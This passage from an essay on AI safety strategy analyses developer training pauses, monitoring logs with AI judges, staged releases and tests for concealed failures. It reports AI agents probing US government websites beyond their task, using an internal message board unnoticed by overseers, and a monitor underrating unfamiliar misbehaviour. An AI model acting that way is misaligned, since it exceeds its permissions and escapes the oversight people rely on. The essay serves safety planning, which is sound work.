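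The September pause was broader, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers carried on as normal. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI planned to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It decided to begin a new training run with more alignment training rather than restart the one involved in the 20 September incident. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

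These are real setbacks for a company in a race, and they show that a discovery can slow capabilities work directly, but they were short. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A company whose capabilities research doubles in speed but stops completely for 25 days a year still makes about 1.86 times its former annual progress. To cancel the doubling, it would have to stop for half the year. Holding back GPT-6.1 did not keep OpenAI from releasing a newer model for long, since its strongest public model by December was GPT-6.2 Astra.

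Pauses of this kind also depend on discovery. OpenAI's agents used their internal message board from May to July, and training continued because nobody had understood what was happening. Slow discovery therefore hurts safety both by delaying the repair and by letting capabilities work continue in the meantime. A pause can also slow discovery. When OpenAI stopped evaluations and tool use in September, it also stopped producing the sessions in which new failures might have appeared, although its staff could still search the old records.

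Companies aren't obliged to pause, either. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company that stops alone may lose ground to one that doesn't, and it will worry about this more if it expects to stop often. Anthropic took more limited steps after its own incidents, freezing the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments, pausing non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability work.

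The September pause is the more encouraging of the two, because an internal alarm triggered it and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. That suggests the company had become more willing to pause. But it was also under heavy public and political pressure, and nobody knows whether it would do the same without that pressure. Relying on such pauses to keep capabilities research from getting ahead of safety research would be unwise. Their more lasting benefit may come from the engineers and computing power they move into safety.

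### Where faster research would help safety most

Automation favours safety research if most of the delay in discovery comes from records that nobody examines. AI judges can read far more sessions than people can, so a developer could shorten the search by buying more computing power. If unexamined records cause even half of the delay, a 30% cut would be well within reach, because it would require removing only 60% of that half. The best investment would then be complete logs and judges to read them. The logs should cover training and evaluation as well as customers' conversations, and the developer should keep them long enough to search again when it learns of a new failure. It also needs people to read flags with lower severity ratings, since OpenAI's monitor often rated unfamiliar misbehaviour too low.

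If agents remain weak at open-ended work in both safety and capabilities research, automation may speed up the two fields about equally. This is bad for safety if it was already falling behind. The developer in the earlier example finds 6 failures a month and repairs 4, so its backlog grows by 2 a month. If capabilities progress doubles and brings twice as many failures, and safety work also doubles, the developer will have 12 new failures a month and repair 8, so the backlog will grow by 4 a month. To prevent this, the developer has to give safety a larger share of its researchers and computing power, and especially of the people who can recognise something new.

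Capabilities research gains the advantage over safety research if the remaining failures are rare or take days to appear, because reading more logs cannot reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet. Money is then better spent on searches that try to provoke failures and on long, monitored trials by staff. A staged release also helps. Suppose a developer would have 500 million conversations a week at full release and starts with 1% of them. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 5 times in the first week instead of 500. The developer can learn as much from those 5 as from 500 if it examines them all.

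A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations would take an average of 20 weeks to appear at the 1% stage. A company that replaces its models every two months will not wait that long, so the size of each stage should depend on how bad an undiscovered failure could be. A few days at 1% may be enough for an ordinary chat model. If the model is an agent that can spend money or delete data, it would make sense to widen access by task as well as by number of users, starting with actions that people can undo.

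None of this helps much with a failure that is both hidden and catastrophic. More logging would record only good behaviour, and a small release might look safe. If developers have reason to expect such failures, they should spend more on tests for concealment, such as steering a model so that it is less likely to recognise a test, and decide before training what evidence would make them stop. Carlsmith regards restraint on capabilities as extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. The case for restraint is strongest for these failures, because a pause that begins only after an incident would come too late.
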